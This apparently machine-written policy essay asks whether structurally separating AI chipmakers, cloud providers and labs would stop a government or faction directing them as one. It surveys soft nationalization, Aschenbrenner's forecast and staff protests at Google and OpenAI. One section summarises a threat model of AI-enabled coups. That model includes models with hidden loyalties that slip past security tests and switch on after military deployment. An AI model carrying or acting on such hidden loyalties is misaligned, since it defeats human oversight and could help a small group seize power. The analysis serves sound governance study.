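# How a government could bring separately owned AI chipmakers, cloud providers and labs under one direction

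## The AI supply chain, structural separation and the routes to state control

The supply chain for frontier AI systems, among the most capable models of their day, has three layers. Chipmakers design and manufacture the processors. Cloud providers fill data centers with these processors and rent out compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run models. AI labs use that compute to develop models and sell access to them. A few American companies now work in all three layers.

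Some reformers want to end that with a rule of structural separation, under which no company could own businesses in more than one layer. No private owner could then control the whole chain. The case for such a rule is mostly about private power. A government, unlike a private owner, can give orders with the force of law and, in an extreme case, take a company over. If officials used those powers to bring separately owned chipmakers, cloud providers and labs under one direction, that would be recombination, even if no company changed hands. Nobody has tried full separation in AI, so most of the evidence on how it would fare against a government comes from other industries and earlier times.

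### From chip order to deployment

Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) names Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as the dominant companies in chips, the lowest layer, and Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the dominant companies in computing, the next layer up. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their circuits, so part of the chip layer lies outside the United States. Writers differ on how many layers to count, and the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, uses four, beginning with chips and cloud infrastructure.

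Anthropic, the lab that develops the Claude models, is a convenient example of how the layers fit together because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its suppliers' terms. It orders capacity long before anyone uses a given model and has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. About $70.7 billion of that falls due within a single year. Chipmakers need customers who can afford enormous orders, and some now provide part of the money themselves. Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment, also offers it financing, and the chip designer AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones.

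AI chips run in data centers, and Anthropic has contracts for that capacity with three cloud providers. Its two largest commitments are at least $121.3 billion to Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). It has also committed $44.9 billion to Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the providers deliver. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to AI supercomputers under a deal that runs through 2029.

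Training uses this compute and a great deal of data to produce the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The lab then needs the cloud providers again to run the model for customers, because every answer Claude gives uses compute. Many customers also buy Claude through accounts they already hold with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee. Such sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

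Cloud providers and AI labs depend on each other, but the labs are more exposed. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Losing a lab would reduce a cloud provider's revenue, but a lab without compute cannot train or sell anything, and Equitable Growth describes switching providers as difficult and costly. Anthropic told investors that its cloud providers might put their own computing needs, or those of rival labs in which they have invested, ahead of Anthropic's. A government that could tell cloud providers whom to serve first would have the same power over Anthropic without having to give it any orders.

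### Who owns what in late 2026

Google spans the whole chain. It designs its own AI processors, runs one of the three largest clouds and develops the Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft also operate in every layer, though less evenly. Amazon designs AI chips, runs the Amazon Web Services cloud and sells its own Nova models alongside Claude. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) describes AI products that "span every layer of the technology stack", including custom chips. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) announced the company's first foundation model trained entirely in-house, and Microsoft also holds rights to OpenAI's models. SpaceX rents supercomputers to Anthropic and develops models that compete with Claude.

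Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each have their main business in one layer of the supply chain, but investments and contracts connect them to the others. After Anthropic's public offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. Amazon's share would rise to 23.6 percent if it converted all the notes it holds. Alongside the offering, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

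OpenAI has many of the same backers. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of it in October 2025, according to OpenAI, but its share is probably lower now because OpenAI has since raised a very large funding round. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced that round in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. All three had paid in full by October 2026, and SoftBank then held about 13 percent, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Amazon holds roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays the Financial Times. Nvidia has also promised OpenAI a financial backstop beyond its investment, which it cut in August from $250 billion to under $120 billion, according to Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop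 halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026).

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The two labs compete with each other and with Amazon's and Microsoft's own models.

### Proposals for structural separation

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* defines structural separation as breaking up big companies so that they cannot own several stages of a supply chain. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, lists several versions for AI. Lawmakers could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. They could also make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses, or bar chip designers from investing in AI developers.

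An earlier proposal from legal scholarship, a Vanderbilt University policy brief (2023), recommended structural separations together with rules against discrimination between customers and a public option for cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) made the case at greater length in a law review article, where separation comes first among the tools they borrow from the law of networks, platforms and utilities. They want governments to set the structure of the market before harms appear. The harms in the Vanderbilt brief are mostly economic, such as distorted markets and weaker innovation, but it also warns that concentration threatens national security and helps to "accumulate private power in relatively few hands".

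The CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, disputes the premise. It calls every stage of the chain intensely competitive and argues that rivals in a neighboring layer can restrain even a dominant company. This argument has some merit. Google and Amazon are among the companies that compete with Nvidia in AI chips, partly because their own clouds are ready customers. A strict separation rule would force them to sell either the chip business or the cloud. But the investments of 2026 have given the reformers a new argument. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said in November that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create deep conflicts of the kind that had worried regulators.

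As of December 2026, no structural separation rule applies to these companies. Google operates in all three layers, and Anthropic could sell $26 billion of stock to its suppliers.

The versions on AI Now's list would also have different effects. Barring cloud companies from developing models would force Google to give up either Gemini or its cloud business, but would not affect Nvidia's holdings. Barring chip designers from investing in labs would cover Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's stake too if lawmakers counted Google as a chip designer. None of the versions would cancel Anthropic's $121.3 billion commitment to Google, because a lab without data centers has to rent them from somebody. Separation can remove common ownership, but each layer would still depend on the others, and a government could use that dependence.

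### Ownership and control

A company's owners have a claim on its profits and the right to sell that claim, while those who control the company decide what it does. In most companies these are roughly the same people, because shares carry votes, but in the leading independent labs they are not.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote on general matters. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. The general vote fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, fills the other four. Suppose one buyer acquired every ordinary share on the market, plus Amazon's and Google's shares, which generally gain votes when they pass to an unaffiliated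 owner. The buyer would have nearly all the profits and 49.9 percent of the general vote, but could not elect a single director against the founders and the trust.

OpenAI's structure differs but has a similar effect. When the company reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held shares worth about $130 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, and Microsoft's were worth about $135 billion. The foundation controls the business despite its slightly smaller stake, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) still described it as in control this December.

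Contracts can also give control over parts of a business. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that the suppliers' shares do not give them these rights, and adds that having the rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Governments can also gain control without ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides control of a frontier model into custody of the system, authority over its release, control of access and the final right to decide, and places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum. Its best example is from mid-2026, when the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, because officials believed that users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the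 problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services had alerted the officials. If so, a government with no shares in Anthropic, and a cloud provider with no vote there, together held back a product that the company had judged ready.

### Four steps of control and four routes to it

State control over an AI company comes in degrees, and a scale of four steps is enough to compare most cases.

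1. **Priority access.** The government's work goes ahead of other customers' work. The company still decides what its products may do and sells the remaining capacity as it likes.
2. **Power to set terms of use.** The government decides what a system may do, or who may have it, over the company's objection. The Fable 5 restriction was a brief instance.
3. **Exclusive use.** A model, a data center or a chip production line serves the government alone. The owners keep their shares and may still make money.
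4. **Ownership.** The government holds the company, or enough of it to appoint the people who run it. A minority stake does not reach this step.

Mandatory reporting and safety testing fall short of the first step because they give officials information but no say. A government also doesn't have to take the steps in order. The Cairo Review expects Washington to gain a say over model releases before it gains priority access to hardware.

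The steps also apply to each layer separately. A government might have priority access to chips and no power over models. To recombine the layers, officials would need to direct all three, or control one so firmly that companies in the other two had to follow. That becomes a serious possibility at the second step, because whoever sets the terms for chips, cloud capacity and models can make the three serve one plan. Priority access might be enough in a shortage, when the lowest-priority buyers get nothing.

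Four routes lead up the scale:

- **Command:** officials issue an order with legal force, such as a rated order, which a company must by law fill before its other orders.
- **Purchasing:** the government uses its weight as a customer to set conditions, which was the issue in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude.
- **Shareholding:** the government buys part of a company, as Washington has with the chipmaker Intel, and gains whatever influence the shares carry.
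- **Takeover:** the government takes possession or ownership of the company, with or without the owners' consent.

The route a government takes does not determine how far it gets. A lab could sign a contract giving a defense ministry exclusive use of a model, which is the third step, without being ordered to. Buying a tenth of a lab in nonvoting shares would cost a government a great deal of money and might not get it to the first step.

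### State-linked coalitions

Whoever might try to bring AI chipmakers, cloud providers and labs under one direction is better described as a state-linked coalition than as "the government". Such a coalition consists of officials who control government powers and company leaders who cooperate with them, out of conviction, for profit or under pressure. Officials disagree with one another, and no group of them could run a frontier lab or a chip plant without help from people inside the companies. The coalition may act lawfully or unlawfully. It might include an entire administration with the support of the legislature, or only a president, a few security officials and two chief executives.

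A government could bring AI chipmakers, cloud providers and labs under one direction in two very different situations. In the first, the country is at war, and its government relies on powers the legislature has granted to use chips, data centers and models for its defense. Courts can review its orders, the powers lapse or come up for renewal, and voters can remove the people who hold them. In the second, a faction uses the same powers to entrench itself, for instance by watching its opponents, disabling rival companies or avoiding an election it expects to lose.

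A government fighting a legitimate war and a faction trying to seize power could both begin by ordering a cloud provider to "reserve this capacity for the defense ministry," and the provider's lawyers may be unable to tell which one they are dealing with. One kind of government can also turn into the other while emergency powers are still in force. Structural separation is hard to judge as a safeguard because any barrier strong enough to stop the faction may also slow the legitimate war effort.

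The two possible errors are not equally serious, though. A country can usually recover from a slow mobilization, unless it loses the war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the concentration of power among the systemic risks of AI, and it classifies a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction, because a society could not recover from it.

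## The view that separate ownership does not stop a state

Structural separation is a rule about who may own what. A state-linked coalition that wants AI chipmakers, cloud providers and labs to work to one plan may not need to own any of them, so on one view the rule would hardly affect it. The writers who have done most to develop this view were thinking about national security rather than competition law, but their reasoning carries over. At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

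1. A state can command a company, buy its products or shares, or take it over.
2. The state needs control over what the company does, and can manage without title to it.
3. An office that coordinates separate companies can do the job of a common owner.
4. Companies usually comply, because refusing would cost them more.

If all four hold, separate ownership would not prevent recombination.

The second premise is mostly a matter of definition. A government that wants a model for cyber operations does not need the dividends, and Amazon and Google can profit from Anthropic without running it. The other three premises are empirical, although the first also depends on which orders officials may lawfully give. The third concerns organization. A common owner can move money, staff and chips between its businesses, while a coordinating office has to do this across companies with their own shareholders,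 contracts and secrets. The fourth depends on what each company stands to lose and whether its staff cooperate.

Some companies may not need much pressure. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that in July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity.

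A government might also need firm control of only one layer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might concentrate work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of cognitive task. The president might use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on production for national defense, to take up so much compute that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model, even though the other labs would remain privately owned. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

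### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expect Washington to gain control over AI labs through many partial measures, without outright ownership. They list thirteen sets of policy levers, each running roughly from mild to severe. Six of them give a fair idea of the range:

| Area | A mild measure | A severe measure |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government advisers | Government approval or appointment of executives |
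| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merging labs or teams into a federal agency |
| Compute | Reporting of chips and large clusters | Government ownership of major clusters |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government allocation of key researchers, in effect conscription |
| Shares | A stake of 10 to 25 percent | A full buyout |

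The other seven sets cover oversight, limits on development, limits on use, research secrecy, cybersecurity, containment of models, and profits and taxes.

Most of these levers would leave the owners in place. One compute measure is a central body that approves large allocations of computing resources, which is the sort of coordinating office the third premise requires. Another lever is a joint committee of officials and executives to manage the labs, for which Cheng and Katzke cite the War Industries Board of the First World War as a precedent. A government could therefore go a long way toward recombination without buying a share. But the list covers only possibilities and leaves the legal feasibility and likely effects of each lever for later work. It illustrates the second premise well but provides little evidence for the first or the fourth.

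Cheng and Katzke regard total nationalization as a last resort. They expect policymakers to fear that the United States would lose its technological lead as a result. They also doubt that the US government has a legal and affordable way to acquire a company like Nvidia, which was worth about $3 trillion when they wrote. They think officials could meet their security goals with the levers alone.

The first two reasons depend on how frightened officials are. A government that believed a rival was about to build a decisive weapon might accept slower innovation and find the money. A faction trying to entrench itself might not care about the national lead. I put more weight on the third reason because it applies to both governments and factions. Anyone who can get what they want through a contract clause or an allocation order has little reason to fight the shareholders of a trillion-dollar company.

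By June 2026, The Cairo Review described soft nationalization as already underway in the United States. In its account, officials first learn what companies are doing through reporting and model evaluations. They then gain a say over training and deployment, and later direct capacity and receive priority access to hardware and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if officials find these measures inadequate or a crisis occurs. The process could speed up if the military came to depend on frontier models, China made a breakthrough, or regulators learned about a large training run too late.

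The evidence so far is mostly from the first stage. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results. President Trump's order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary process for labs to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect this access, even though the order makes it voluntary. Even so, early access falls short of the first step of control. The restriction on Claude Fable 5 went further, but it was temporary and applied to one product. None of these measures put chipmakers, cloud providers and labs under a single office.

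### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in June 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. He expected the change to come suddenly, like the government's response to Covid in March 2020, when Congress appropriated trillions within weeks of officials dismissing fears about the virus.

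Aschenbrenner did not think government direction had to involve literal nationalization. He suggested that the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, and that one possibility was a joint venture between the major cloud providers, the AI labs and the government. This would bring the cloud providers and labs under government direction, while Congress would pay for much of the chipmaking. The companies could all keep their separate shareholders.

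Little of this has happened. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found no merger of labs, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coalition of democracies. Washington had also loosened export controls on chips, although Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security. The labs were no closer to merging by the end of the year. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and was still competing with OpenAI.

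Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, perhaps of AI autonomously hacking critical systems, to help push Washington into action, and that trigger has arguably arrived. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using it to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. The administration responded with the voluntary access channel.

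He was more accurate about defense contracting. Dubach points to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and to Claude's approval for classified networks, the first for any AI model. In November 2025 the administration also launched the Genesis Mission, which assigned the Department of Energy's laboratories to work on AI for science. The administration described the mission in language borrowed from the Manhattan Project, a government program that relied on private contractors.

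Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true. For now, the evidence favors Cheng and Katzke's gradual version. The two forecasts differ a good deal on speed and on how far the government will go, but neither requires the government to own the companies.

### How much a faction would need

A faction might seize power with far less than a national project. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that seizing and holding power has always taken many people, because soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the state running. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to carry out a coup in an established democracy.

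They describe several ways it might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The people who run an AI project could build secret loyalties into a system that security tests don't detect and that take effect after the military has deployed it. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to a model with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gather power until they were ready to act. All this assumes AI that can replace large numbers of people in government and the armed forces. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument is based on reasoning about how one could work.

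If that reasoning is right, a faction would need only one lab with a leading model, one cloud provider with enough data centers to run it, and the chips already installed there. It might not need the chipmaker's cooperation for quite a while, since installed chips keep working. The fourth premise then becomes much easier to satisfy, because most companies could refuse as long as one lab and one cloud provider complied. With an integrated company such as Google, the faction would have to win over or coerce one set of executives. Structural separation would raise that to two, which is an obstacle but not a large one.

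Rival labs may offer better protection. If several have models of similar strength, the faction has less of an advantage, and people outside it have the expertise to discover a secret loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share frontier systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Structural separation would not guarantee rival labs. It divides each supply chain between owners without creating another, so a fully separated industry could still have only one leading lab.

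### The case for a single project

Some writers would welcome bringing these companies under one direction, at least in the right hands. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The usual reason is security, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading American labs as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing the weights. Aschenbrenner thinks adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical defense of the data centers, and that only a government can provide some of these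 measures.

A single project might also reduce racing, since a competing lab that stops to investigate a safety problem may fall behind. Aschenbrenner imagines a project that must decide whether to delay its next training run by three months when its safety measurements have become ambiguous. A project with a secure lead could accept the delay, whereas private labs would all have to agree to slow down.

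Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes sharing the project with allies through a US-led partnership of governments and companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, increase its investment if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Access to scarce AI chips would be a key incentive to join. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by big technology companies. The case also rests partly on cost, because if the trends of 2024 continued, a training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, which few companies could afford. The partnership would use chip supply to draw in separately owned labs, relying on the dependence between layers that structural separation leaves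 in place.

Ackerman (2026) also makes a case from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objecting to leaving it with oligarchs. Reformers who favor structural separation also distrust private power, but they want to divide it, while Ackerman wants the public to take it over.

### The case against a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions each of these benefits. A merged Western project would end most racing between Western labs, but China might respond by speeding up its own work. The merged project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would also be a more tempting target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several separate labs.

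The authors are more worried about concentrated power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to the rest of the world. They accept that good design could help. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, suggests a board with binding authority from Congress, thresholds at which work must stop, protected channels for dissent and a response plan for internal power grabs. Forethought asks what would make an enormously powerful project keep to such checks. Officials can reverse rules they made themselves, whereas competing companies have to worry about their rivals under any policy. The authors' best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad", but they stress how uncertain they are.

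Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar judgment from a different starting point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. They rate a US national project low on the risk of misuse, because it would limit the spread of dangerous models, but high on the risks of war, loss of control over AI and permanent bad government. They rate lightly regulated private development high on misuse and loss of control, and moderate on war and permanent bad government. These ratings are their own judgments, but they suggest that centralization would reduce the danger from rogue users while increasing the danger from the state itself.

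Forethought also disputes that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two projects, and antitrust law favors having more than one. Governments can get involved through defense contracts and partnerships without merging the projects. This is compatible with the second premise, since contracts can give a state a good deal of control, but there is a difficulty for the third. There is only one president, and Forethought reasons that officials have limited attention, so the more projects there are, the less closely the government can integrate with each. A coordinating office may therefore direct five companies less thoroughly than one. The wartime production agencies provide better evidence of how large that difference is than anything in AI so far.

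Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes both government ownership and looser "partnerships". He expects officials to pick winners and companies to spend their effort pleasing politicians. He cites as precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn was appointed to help fix the board, but concluded that the industry's hold on it was so entrenched that it had to be abolished. Thierer also fears that officials with influence over AI companies would use it to shape the answers people get from those companies' models.

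These are reasons why a state should not direct AI companies, but they do little to show that it could not. One of his examples supports the view that a state can direct a company someone else owns. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, although Nippon Steel owns it.

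## The view that separate firms and their staff can refuse

Separate ownership can stop a state only if some companies refuse what officials ask, and this view starts from the fact that some do. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026 and went to court over the penalty. Officials who wanted to bring a chipmaker, a cloud provider and a lab under one plan would need all three to give in, and any of them might do what Anthropic did.

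### What each extra owner adds

Suppose officials want a chipmaker to redirect its next shipments, a cloud provider to clear several data centers, and a lab to train a model without its usual limits. If one company owns all three businesses, the officials have to win over one chief executive and board, and the company's managers will pass the instructions down. If the businesses have separate owners, the officials must order, persuade or sue each one. Each company has directors who answer to different shareholders, and lawyers who will ask what authority the order rests on. Any of the three can negotiate, go to court or call a reporter. Every refusal takes time to overcome, during which judges, legislators and voters may notice what the officials are attempting.

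Some of this would happen anyway, since an integrated company also has lawyers, investors and a public.

| Obstacle for officials | With one integrated company | What separate ownership adds |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | One board decides for every layer | Several boards, any of which may say no |
| Lawsuits | One plaintiff, probably a rich one | More plaintiffs, so settling with one does not end the matter |
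| Publicity | Staff and investors may talk | Customers and suppliers in other layers also see what has changed |
| Staff | Engineers can protest or quit | Very little |
| Exposure to threats | Officials can threaten one business to get their way in another | A threat to one company does not reach the others |

The most valuable effect of separate ownership is probably that it makes government control harder to keep secret. If Google moved its own chips from Gemini to a secret government project, only people at Google would need to know, but if it took away capacity it had promised to Anthropic, Anthropic would notice very quickly and could sue. The contracts that make these companies depend on one another also let each one see what is happening to its suppliers and customers. A secrecy order might still keep them quiet. American telephone companies helped with government surveillance for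 years without telling their customers.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the lab that builds Gemini, tried in the spring of 2026 to convince senior managers that Google would give in to the Pentagon. His memo cited Google's large share of government contracts and its antitrust troubles, which exposed the company to threats. A company that only developed models would have fewer such weaknesses, although it might also have less money to fight the government.

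A refusal by a chipmaker, cloud provider or lab can block officials if no other company in the same layer will help. If Anthropic refuses but OpenAI agrees, Anthropic's refusal hinders officials much less. Structural separation between layers doesn't ensure that all the companies within a layer will refuse.

In an open letter of February 2026, "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in. The signers said this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. A government can bargain this way when the companies are separate, and antitrust law may also make their executives wary of agreeing on a common answer.

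### How hard it would be to commandeer a lab

A government that overcame a company's refusal would still need its staff. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by a former member of a lab's technical staff who writes as jhallard, assumes that a determined government will find some legal way to get what it wants, and considers what might then happen to the lab.

In jhallard's scenario, officials force Anthropic to retrain a model that refuses to help with surveillance or automated killing. Anthropic delivers the new version, but takes twice as long as usual because staff have stopped working late and started protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors get scared, the lab struggles to pay for the compute it has ordered, and the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats.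 The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

This scenario is a thought experiment, and events have already cast doubt on the financial part. Anthropic fought openly with the Pentagon in February and still sold shares to the public in November. But nobody had forced it to retrain a model or driven out its senior researchers, so the rest of the scenario remains untested.

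The argument depends heavily on unwritten know-how. In jhallard's account, frontier training, unlike steelmaking, has no recipe. Experiments succeed for reasons that the people running them can't explain, and a few researchers' judgment separates the leading labs from the rest. Meta hired researchers from rival labs with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up when jhallard wrote in 2026. If Meta could not buy this knowledge, a government agency would have trouble requisitioning it.

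Staff know-how is a much stronger barrier to building the next model than to using the current one. A state-linked coalition that only wants to use an existing system needs the weights, enough chips and some competent operators. jhallard estimates that a captured model would fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months, which matters a great deal in a long technological race but hardly at all to a faction trying to get through one election. AI may also be reducing the amount of unwritten knowledge, because AI systems that write code and run experiments work from written instructions and leave records. Officials can demand those documents from a company more easily than they can demand an engineer's intuition.

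Researchers can also quit. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many of the most important people at the labs are rich enough not to need the job. Anthropic exists because senior OpenAI employees left over safety. But officials can discourage departures. Many researchers hold visas, and jhallard suggests that the government could speed up renewals, or relax security clearance rules, for those who work at cooperative labs. People who leave also need somewhere to go, and rival labs provide that whether or not they own a cloud business.

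A model's weights and code may be stored on several companies' machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, for instance. This makes it hard for officials to deny a model to everyone else, since they would have to deal with every company that runs it. But it may make the model easier for officials to obtain, because they need only one copy and can approach whichever company is most willing. Encryption and contracts may still limit what a cloud provider can hand over.

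Once the military has its own copy of a model, a company's later refusal may achieve little. Turner believes that Google supplies classified networks with servers that have no connection to the company. If so, Google could stop sending updates but could not see how the military was using the model or switch it off. More than 580 Google employees made a similar point about monitoring in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

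### Protests at Google and OpenAI

In 2018, Google's staff pressured the company into giving up its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage as part of targeting. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and Turner adds that these led it to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

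The campaigns of 2026 began with the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal targeting. It had more than 200 signatures by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by March 10, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI still announced a deal with the Pentagon on February 27. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the controversy, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The protest may have improved the terms, but it didn't stop OpenAI from supplying the Pentagon.

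In March, employees of competing labs filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. Only 18 people from Google DeepMind signed it, but Google's signers included Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. This small group seems to have affected the government more than the letter did. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief made some officials more worried about relying on Google, which had already given up one military contract. The Pentagon still trusted Google less because of the Maven protest eight years earlier.

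AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that in late April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures.

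Its signers won no visible concessions. The contract says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thinks the contract requires Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses. He also thinks OpenAI's published terms protect more firmly against some kinds of surveillance.

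Several people then resigned, including Turner. When he wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security. Collins (2026) used Mayrhofer's complaint that management had lost its moral compass as a headline in June. Dean left in August, but nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon. The researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori, both also at DeepMind, resigned in October. Liguori had used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the contract, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

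The resignations have not changed the contract, but Liguori's may change DeepMind's employment terms, which forbid staff from ever criticizing the company. She published the terms, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google is now looking to amend them. An amendment could make it easier for the next person to speak out.

Some DeepMind staff in London are trying to turn these individual protests into a collective right to refuse. In May, 98 percent of Communication Workers Union members at the lab backed a bid for recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Fortune (2026) noted that DeepMind's employees in general had not voted. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed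 to talks through a public mediation body.

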